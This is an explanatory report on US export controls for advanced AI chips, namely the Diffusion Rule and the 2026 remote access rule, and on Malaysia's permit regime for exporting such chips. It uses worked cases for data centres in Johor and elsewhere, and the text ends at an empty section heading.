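# The US AI Diffusion Rule, Malaysia's chip permits and the regulation of offshore AI computing

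## Offshore data centres and what the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI), and it has tightened those restrictions in stages since October 2022 to keep the chips from Chinese companies. Some of those companies now rent chips they cannot buy, using them remotely in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries.

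Three sets of rules affect this trade. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could receive. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move US AI chips out of the country. In November 2026, the United States adopted a remote access rule, which requires licences for some offshore data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued both American rules. It never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but no other US rule has set a numerical limit on the chips that a country like Malaysia may hold.

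### Who is who in an offshore data centre

Renting a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can involve up to four parties. A landlord, or colocation operator, supplies the building, power and cooling. One such landlord is DayOne, which used to belong to the Chinese company GDS Holdings. A second company owns the chips and installs them in the landlord's halls. A cloud seller sells time on the chips. The seller is often the chip owner, known in the industry as a neocloud, but it can also be a separate company that leases capacity from the owner and resells it. The remote user sends in programs and data and gets results back without handling the hardware.

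US export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. Shipping a server to Johor exports its chips to the server's owner, whose identity matters under US law. When a company in Beijing logs in to that server, no chip is exported to the company.

BIS took this position in an advisory opinion, a letter answering one company's questions about cloud computing. BIS (2009) reasoned that a firm selling computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service falls outside the export rules. The seller is not the exporter of any results the customer takes away, and it need not ask about the customer's nationality. However, US persons still could not knowingly help certain missile programmes, or chemical and biological weapons programmes anywhere, by selling computing power. The export rules could also apply to any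 non-public software or manuals the seller sent the customer.

Lawyers usually cite a second letter as confirmation, though it settled a narrower point. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed whether a foreign customer who runs a program on a US server, without downloading it, receives an export of software. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and concluded that the customer does not. Neither letter dealt with data centres full of restricted AI chips in a third country, but the reasoning was easy to extend to them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same hardware would have needed a licence.

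### Measuring chips by computing power

US rules count computing power rather than chips, and measure it in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number it handles). Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and multiplying by bit length compensates for this.

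Nvidia's H100, the chip that most discussions of these caps use as their yardstick, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits the speed halves and the product stays the same. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. The US measure leaves that out.)

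A White House estimate gives nearly the same figure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) cites the White House as equating 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP each. Dividing most of the Diffusion Rule's limits by that figure gives round numbers, which suggests that BIS chose a number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP. Newer chips use up a TPP limit faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 B200s.

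### A buyer's path through the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. It required a licence to ship H100-class chips anywhere in the world. Until then, a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy them without one. Exceptions, quotas and authorisations determined who would get chips in practice, and a buyer planning a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore would have had to work through them in roughly the following order.

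The rule's requirements depended first on the chips' destination. BIS (2025) placed the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, in a top tier where locally or allied-owned companies could receive chips without applying for a licence. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in export law). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia among them. Malaysia and Singapore, like most of the world, were in the middle tier.

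The next test was where the buyer was headquartered. A company counted as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever it did business. BIS would have reviewed its application under a presumption of denial, and it could not have used any of the routes for H100-class chips described below. This test predated the Diffusion Rule, as BIS had required licences for these buyers since November 2023.

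A buyer that passed could start with the exception for small orders, which allowed 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied per ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. The buyer had to sign a certification, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy. Any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice. The exception did not cover transfers within a country, so a Malaysian buyer could not have relied on it to resell the servers to another company in Malaysia.

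Buyers needed a licence for anything larger. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached that country's allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and refuse applications after that. The allocation was a cumulative total for 2025 to 2027 and did not count chips delivered earlier. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have had its allocation raised by up to 100 per cent, but BIS's list of such governments was empty when it issued the rule. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve quota speculatively. Licences would generally have lasted one year.

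Large operators could obtain chips outside the country allocation by becoming validated end users, companies that BIS has vetted in advance. The rule created two kinds of validated end user.

Universal status was for companies based in the top tier. A holder could build data centres in any country outside the bottom tier, but could place at most 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the top tier and at most 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A US holder also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 across the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia and 70,000 in Singapore. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that 7 per cent would likely come to "hundreds of thousands of chips". That was true only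 for very large fleets, since a company would need about 1.4 million chips for 7 per cent to reach even 100,000.

Companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, one country at a time. The limit on chips rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s per company at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set these limits one generation behind what it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. National status also required an arrangement between the host government and the United States, so a Malaysian applicant could have met every technical standard and still had to wait for its government to reach one.

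| Route for chips bound for Malaysia | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per ultimate parent | 26,900,000 a year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, all buyers together, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| The same, with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| National status, per company, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
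| National status, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
| National status, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 |
| National status, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |
| Universal status, per company | 7% of the company's total | depends on its fleet |

Holders of either status had to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and to drop Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains. They also had to report investments by Chinese entities above a very low threshold and account for their chips twice a year. An applicant for national status also had to list its customers and show it could verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

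### How three buyers would have fared

A US cloud company that wanted to install 60,000 H100s in Johor would have needed no further licence if it had universal status and its worldwide fleet came to at least 857,000 H100s or the equivalent. It would still have had to notify BIS of the new site 180 days before the first shipment. Without universal status, it could have sought national status for Malaysia or applied for an ordinary licence. The rule is unclear on how an ordinary application would have been decided. One paragraph gives applicants from top-tier countries a presumption of approval with no ceiling, but another requires refusal for any middle-tier destination whose allocation has run out, and 60,000 H100s is more than Malaysia's basic allocation.

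If a Singapore-based landlord leased its Malaysian halls to a neocloud that owned the chips, the neocloud would have been the applicant. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the party owning the chips should apply, and that BIS knew that others might own the building, guard it or use the machines. If the neocloud also had its headquarters in Singapore, it could have brought in about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception. To bring in more, it would have had to compete with every other ordinary buyer for Malaysia's 50,000, or seek national status, with a separate authorisation for each country. BIS could still have demanded written assurances from the landlord about matters the tenant did not control, such as physical security. If the landlord also ran the servers, it would have needed its own authorisation.

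Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company would have faced a presumption of denial for a single H100. This would have changed little, because the subsidiary had already lost most of its ability to buy such chips in 2023. It could still rent them, and the rule restricted only some rentals. Holders of universal or national status needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for customers based outside the top tier, including Chinese and Malaysian ones. A closed model is one whose developer does not share its weights, the numbers that training produces. The control started at 10^26 computing operations and exempted any model weaker than the best one with published weights. The same provision expressly allowed holders to rent out chips for inference, which means running a finished model. For sellers without either status, BIS added only a "red flag",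 a warning that training such a model for a customer outside the top tier might make them party to an illegal export of its weights.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that advanced models might enable chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave two aims that bear more directly on South-East Asia: to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to counter "serious circumvention" of the existing controls. A limit on total chip exports serves the second aim because customs officers and auditors struggle to learn who is behind each order, and a limit restricts the damage when they fail.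 BIS also argued that allocations running to 2027 would give industry predictability.

Nvidia objected at once. TechTarget quotes Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, calling the rule a "sweeping overreach" and "a 200-plus page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Nvidia had sales to lose, but its complaint about the rule's breadth has some merit, since the caps applied even to buyers with no connection to China. European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed, because only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17 were in the same position as Malaysia.

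The limit would have been tight for Malaysia. An H100 draws around 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, so 50,000 of them need some 65 megawatts before cooling. That is about enough for one large data-centre campus, which would have had to serve all ordinary buyers in the country for three years. Further growth would have depended on American cloud companies using part of their 7 per cent there, on national authorisations that required an arrangement with Washington, and to a small extent on orders under the exception. The rule would probably not have stopped Malaysia's data-centre boom, but it would have given the United States much of the control over its size.

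The rule seems poorly designed to limit how much computing Chinese customers could rent offshore. It would have capped how many chips could reach Malaysia, whoever used them, but let Chinese customers rent those chips for most purposes short of training a frontier model. Scarcity might have restricted these customers indirectly, by raising rents or pushing them to the back of the queue, but a neocloud would have had little reason to turn away one that paid well.

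### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it intended to rescind it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, would formalise the decision, and that in the meantime Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce the rule. Many accounts wrongly state that BIS rescinded the rule that month, such as *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a note from later in May by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent.

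The notice took 18 months. BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. According to the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News's *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS meant to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. The rule's text remained in the export regulations throughout. Companies could ignore the caps, but nobody could be sure which of the rule's other changes still applied.

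One of those doubts concerned Chinese buyers abroad. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the 2023 controls, which were based on where a company was headquartered. It placed H100-class chips under the new worldwide licence requirement and left a separate clause on Chinese-owned companies outside China to cover less powerful chips and memory. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for an H100. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement remained in full force, wherever the subsidiary operated.

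The remote access rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and removed its worldwide licence requirement, tiers, country allocations and control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two provisions remain. One is a licence exception that lets chips move between factories and warehouses during manufacture. The other gives the US worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so an H100 made in Taiwan is subject to US export law in Malaysia even if it has never been in the United States.

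## How Malaysia's permit for US AI chips works

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own control on advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that "all exports" of these chips now needed a Strategic Trade Permit. The law behind the announcement is narrower, so exporters have had to work out whether to follow the law or the announcement.

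The ministry acted under American pressure. Earlier that month, according to TechNode Global, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected intermediaries of smuggling chips to China. The draft would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for a few months, with some exemptions continuing after that. MIDF Research, a Malaysian investment research house, expected little harm to the country's data centres and thought cloud companies might rush to place orders before the rule arrived. BIS announced new curbs in November 2026, with the remote access rule.

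Malaysia was also negotiating over a threatened 25 per cent US tariff. The economist Geoffrey Williams, quoted in Khoo Mohd Sani's *Trade Permit Requirement For AI Chips Shows Malaysia's Commitment To Transparency*, thought the permit gave Malaysia "a much better chance" of lowering the tariff.

### Which chips and which journeys

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), issued by the official who runs Malaysia's export permits, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times that threshold.

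Weaker chips also fall under the directive if they have a high enough performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 qualifies if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 qualifies if its density is at least 3.2. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The directive also covers computers and circuit boards that contain a qualifying chip, including complete servers.

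The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the chip thresholds mirror the American ones and that the directive, unlike the ministry's statement, does not mention US origin. A Chinese-made chip of the same power would therefore be subject to the same requirements.

The directive applies to exports, transhipments and transits. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Strategic Trade Act, defines an export of goods as taking them out of Malaysia by land, sea or air. No sale is necessary, so returning a faulty server to a factory in Taiwan or driving one across the causeway to Singapore is an export. Transit means bringing goods into Malaysia in order to take them out again. Transhipment means unloading goods and sending them onward under a single shipping document covering the whole journey. Goods in Malaysia's free-trade zones are not exempt.

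The directive covers exporters, intermediaries and freight forwarders as well as the chips' owner. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) describes it as creating "a legal liability for Malaysian freight forwarders". The ministry and the US State Department held a workshop for freight forwarders in October 2025.

### Notice, decision and penalties

Under the Strategic Trade Act, goods on the Strategic Items List, Malaysia's list of weapons and sensitive technology, always need a permit. For unlisted goods, a "catch-all" provision, section 12, requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to believe that the goods will or may be used for a "restricted activity". Restricted activities are supporting weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them, and doing business with people who do. The ministry used section 12 for AI chips because they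 were not on the list.

Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter emails an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which tells the exporter by email whether the shipment needs a permit. The authority may also block an export under section 12. That section sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so an exporter who gives the minimum 30 days' notice may not get an answer within that time.

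An application for a permit must include the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. The ministry can attach conditions to a permit and later suspend or revoke it. If it does so on grounds of national interest or national security, the minister decides what those terms mean, and no court may review that decision. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme may apply for one permit to cover several shipments.

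Failing to notify is an offence even without intent. The guideline gives these maximum penalties:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| With intent or knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | RM20 million (about US$5 million) |
| Without intent or knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | RM10 million (about US$2.5 million) |

The 2010 bill gives the same penalty figures as minimums, but the ministry and Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's note, give them as maximums. For a company moving hundreds of servers, the largest fine could be less than the servers are worth.

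### Does every export need a permit?

The ministry's statement says that every export of a US-origin AI chip needs a permit, but section 12 applies only to exporters who know of or suspect a restricted activity. A company moving servers between ordinary commercial data centres will rarely have reason to suspect one.

Rahmat Lim reads the law literally, so that an exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion need not notify anyone, but adds that the ministry might still insist on notice in every case. Baker McKenzie also thinks the directive applies only if there is a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. It leaves open how closely the ministry will examine other exports, including sales to Chinese technology companies for use in AI. A third firm, DNH, repeats the ministry's "all exports" wording and then sets out the narrower test without reconciling the two.

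Under the guideline's broad approach, exporters should submit the form whenever a chip meets the technical thresholds or they cannot tell whether it does. The guideline does not mention suspicion at that step, but Rahmat Lim's version adds the condition that the shipment may involve a restricted activity.

The ministry could defend its reading by arguing that publishing the directive put everyone on notice. Under the bill, the duty to notify also arises when the authorities have informed someone that an item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity, and the directive describes advanced AI chips as items that "may be used" in one. But the directive's own paragraph on notification bases the duty on knowledge or reasonable suspicion, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict an exporter who had neither.

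Even so, submitting the form is safer, since it requires only a month's wait and some paperwork. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management told Khoo Mohd Sani that multinationals would find the rule manageable, while smaller local firms without strong legal support could struggle. The chip industry supported the permit but wanted clearer instructions. In Khoo Mohd Sani's *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility*, Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, asked "what needs to be reported and what constitutes notification to authorities".

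### Sending servers from Johor to Jakarta

Suppose a neocloud wants to send 40 of its Nvidia servers, each holding eight H100s, from Johor to a data centre in Jakarta on 1 March. The servers exceed the thresholds, so under the guideline the neocloud should submit the form by 30 January.

It should check its customer first. The guideline's warning signs include large orders from new or unknown companies, buyers that are shell companies, free-zone deliveries with no clear onward destination, and orders for more chips than a data centre appears to need. An established operator in Jakarta could probably explain an order for 320 chips more easily than a company registered the month before.

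The neocloud must list on the form the model, quantity and origin of the chips, the route and carrier, and the name and address of the end user. It must also state what the chips are for, whether the end user is a military body, and whether any sanctions or official warnings apply to that user.

If the Secretariat replies that the shipment needs no permit, the neocloud has met its Malaysian obligations. Otherwise it applies for a permit, attaching Nvidia's classification and the US re-export licence. The directive requires that licence without exception, but the form's checklist marks it "if applicable", so a shipment that needs no licence under US law can presumably still get a Malaysian permit.

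Asking for the US licence matters most when the buyer is Chinese. Malaysian law does not treat an AI company as suspect merely because it is Chinese, but a permit application for a shipment to a Chinese AI company would normally stall without the US licence. This safeguard depends on the exporter notifying the ministry.

The landlord of the Johor hall has no duty to notify if it plays no part in the shipment, though the freight forwarder may be liable. The directive would not apply if the neocloud moved the servers to Kuala Lumpur instead, because they would still be in Malaysia.

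### What the permit leaves out

The directive does not restrict importing chips for use in Malaysia, installing them there or renting them to a foreign customer. The day after the announcement, Oh Ei Sun of the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia told Khoo Mohd Sani that it did not restrict such imports, and therefore expected no effect on local data centres.

The directive would not have covered one widely reported case, even if it had been in force. TechNode Global cites a Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of data, planning to train an AI model on 300 rented servers. The directive would not have applied because they brought data in and the servers stayed where they were. Taking the finished model home would not have triggered it either. The Strategic Trade Act can treat sending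 software abroad as an export, but the directive lists only hardware.

Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister responsible for investment, trade and industry, has confirmed this limit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 he said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company facing allegations that it might have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If companies buy chips for use in their own data centres, Johari said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

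### Developments since July 2025

The ministry presented the permit as a way to close a gap while it considered adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List, but a year later it had still not added them. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), which records Malaysia's July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization, describes the chips as "unlisted". Adding them would settle the argument over section 12, since listed goods need a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects. DNH also mentions amendments to the Act proposed for 2026.

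The ministry does not seem to have published how many notices it has received or how many permits it has granted or refused. There is also little sign of enforcement. In AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Johari says that Malaysia has yet to receive evidence of data-centre tenants trading or re-exporting chips in breach of US rules. He wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. Malaysia was nevertheless investigating Speedmatrix by then (18 November).

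A trade agreement with the United States could take Malaysia much further. Article 5.2 of MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, signed on 26 October 2025, requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process. Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls, and help restrict its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List, a US blacklist of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. The wording leaves unclear whether Article 5.2 covers US rules adopted after the signing. If it does, Malaysia would probably need a new law on renting out chips to match the remote access rule.

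The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by 23 June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Three weeks later, The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding. There has been no sign of ratification since. On 1 December, Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reported that Malaysia wants Washington to count Malaysia's commitments under the agreement when setting new tariffs.

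### The instructions of November 2026

Malaysia has no law on renting out chips, so the government has relied on advice to data centres. On 18 November 2026 Johari said that data centres in Malaysia should comply with the new US restrictions. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry was asking the US government to explain the licensing requirements and how the rules affected data-centre services to third parties. The ministry planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official details.

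More specific advice followed on 24 November, after the United States put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, its subsidiary Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise every operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry's statement, which also uses the word "advising". The ministry named no penalty for ignoring the advice. The Strategic Trade Act lets the minister ban exports to a named company, but that power would not stop a landlord from leasing data centre space to that company.

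Johari said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. The government wants companies planning new sites to disclose each site's operator and location, and how many chips they will bring in.

The government has a lot of investment to protect. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, now in Shanghai, thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never be built.

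## How to tell whether a shipment or a computing contract needs a US licence now

Since 19 November 2026 the remote access rule has governed whether an exporter may send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad, and whether the data centre may rent them to Chinese companies. Most cases depend on where the buyer is headquartered, where the chips are going, how much computing power Chinese companies will get, and what they will use it for. The destination alone can make a licence necessary, even if no Chinese company rents the chips.

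### The buyer's headquarters

An exporter needs a licence to supply H100-class chips to any company outside the United States if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed the test for overseas subsidiaries. Beijing criticised the guidance, but according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

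A Singapore company with Chinese investors can pass the test, which does not depend on the nationality of shareholders. However, under the remote access rule, BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, so checking the address on the order form is not enough.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of each product to the two, set at half the volume shipped to US customers. The recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

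### The chips' destination

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer passes the headquarters test. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster says that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, and that shipments already in transit have a conditional 30-day grace period.

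The requirement also covers transfers inside the five countries. US export law defines a transfer as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. A neocloud that sells its servers to another company in Malaysia therefore needs a licence. It generally does not need one to move them from Johor to Kuala Lumpur if it carries on the same business. Sending servers from Johor to Jakarta now usually requires a US licence as well as the Malaysian paperwork.

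Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence. The exporter must report the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption removes only the requirement based on destination, so an American cloud company in Johor must still obey the limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

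This gives American companies an advantage in Malaysia. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule does not limit how many chips they may bring in. A Singaporean or Malaysian neocloud, however, must apply to BIS even if all its customers are local.

### How much computing power Chinese companies will get

The rule's main innovation is to require a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies failing the headquarters test access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The limit counts only the computing power these companies can use, so a site with 10,000 H100s can stay below it by renting only 500 to them.

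Dividing the limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips that would reach it:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The B300's figure is based on its 4-bit speed of about 15,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia sells a version of the chip in racks of 72, and three full racks would exceed the limit.

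This is little computing power by industry standards. The 760 H100s would fill 95 ordinary servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year under its small-order exception. In a year, 760 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of their top speed could perform roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the Diffusion Rule's training controls would have started. A Chinese company could still train a useful model below the limit, but probably not one that could compete with the best models.

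BIS designed the control to cover running models as well as training them, so on this point it is stricter than the Diffusion Rule.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might combine the sites' computing power, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

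A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent, unconnected data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them. Training one large model across all ten would be difficult, and connecting them to do so might make them "linked". Running copies of a finished model at each site would be much easier. The limit therefore seems better suited to preventing large training runs than to restricting the total computing power a determined customer can assemble.

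The control covers complete servers as well as chips. A server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips is subject to it no matter how little of the rest of the server is American. US export law often exempts foreign-made goods if American parts account for only a small share of their value, but that exemption does not cover these servers.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre may exceed the limit without a licence if its Chinese customers use the extra computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that selects videos on a social network or products in an online shop. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the exempted access only for this purpose, and that the exemption carries reporting requirements.

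BIS reasons that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced general-purpose models. That is a fair description of the software, but the exemption leaves powerful hardware with companies that often develop both, and the chips that rank videos could train a language model at other times. Engineers have begun to build recommenders with the same kind of neural network as language models, so an auditor could not always tell them apart by watching the machines. How narrow the exemption is in practice will depend on how strictly BIS enforces the word "exclusively". Enforcement would probably require job records or technical monitoring as well as a customer's signature.

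The following cases show how the four tests combine. All of them concern new transactions.

| Case | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys H100s | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| A Singaporean neocloud imports 100 H100s into Johor for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company imports 5,000 H100s into Johor and rents none to Chinese companies | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
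| The same company imports them to rent 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because the rental exceeds 12,000,000 TPP |
| A Japanese neocloud buys H100s for Osaka and rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer | No |
| The Japanese neocloud later raises the rental to 900 | Yes, before the change |
| It rents the 900 to a Chinese retailer solely for product recommendations | No, but it must meet the reporting requirements |

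### What the parties must know and who must apply

The limit on computing power applies when an exporter has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from evidence that someone deliberately avoided the facts. A server maker could not safely ignore a neocloud's announcement that a Chinese AI company had reserved most of its new hall. The server maker would be in a better position if it had asked for the customer list, checked the owners and found nothing suspicious.

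The exporter needs the licence for a new shipment. But if a data centre begins supplying Chinese companies above the limit after the chips are installed, BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale. A neocloud that bought its servers second-hand therefore has the same duty as one that ordered them from Nvidia.

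The position of a colocation landlord is less clear. The word "operator" could describe a company that runs only the building, but such a landlord neither owns the chips nor decides who uses them, so the neocloud is the more natural applicant. The landlord still faces some risk, because a separate provision of US export law forbids anyone to store or service goods they know are involved in a violation. A landlord that learns its tenant is ignoring the rule may not be able to keep supplying power and cooling legally.

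For the headquarters requirement, BIS's May 2026 guidance allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the export rules to continue using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". Operators would be unwise to rely on this for rentals above the new limit, because the remote access rule sets its own deadline for those rentals.

BIS will review applications to supply Chinese companies above the limit case by case, without presuming approval or refusal. It can therefore treat a carmaker designing parts differently from a laboratory training a frontier model. But operators will be signing long leases or ordering chips without knowing whether BIS will allow the contract that would pay for them.

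### Services that existed before the rule

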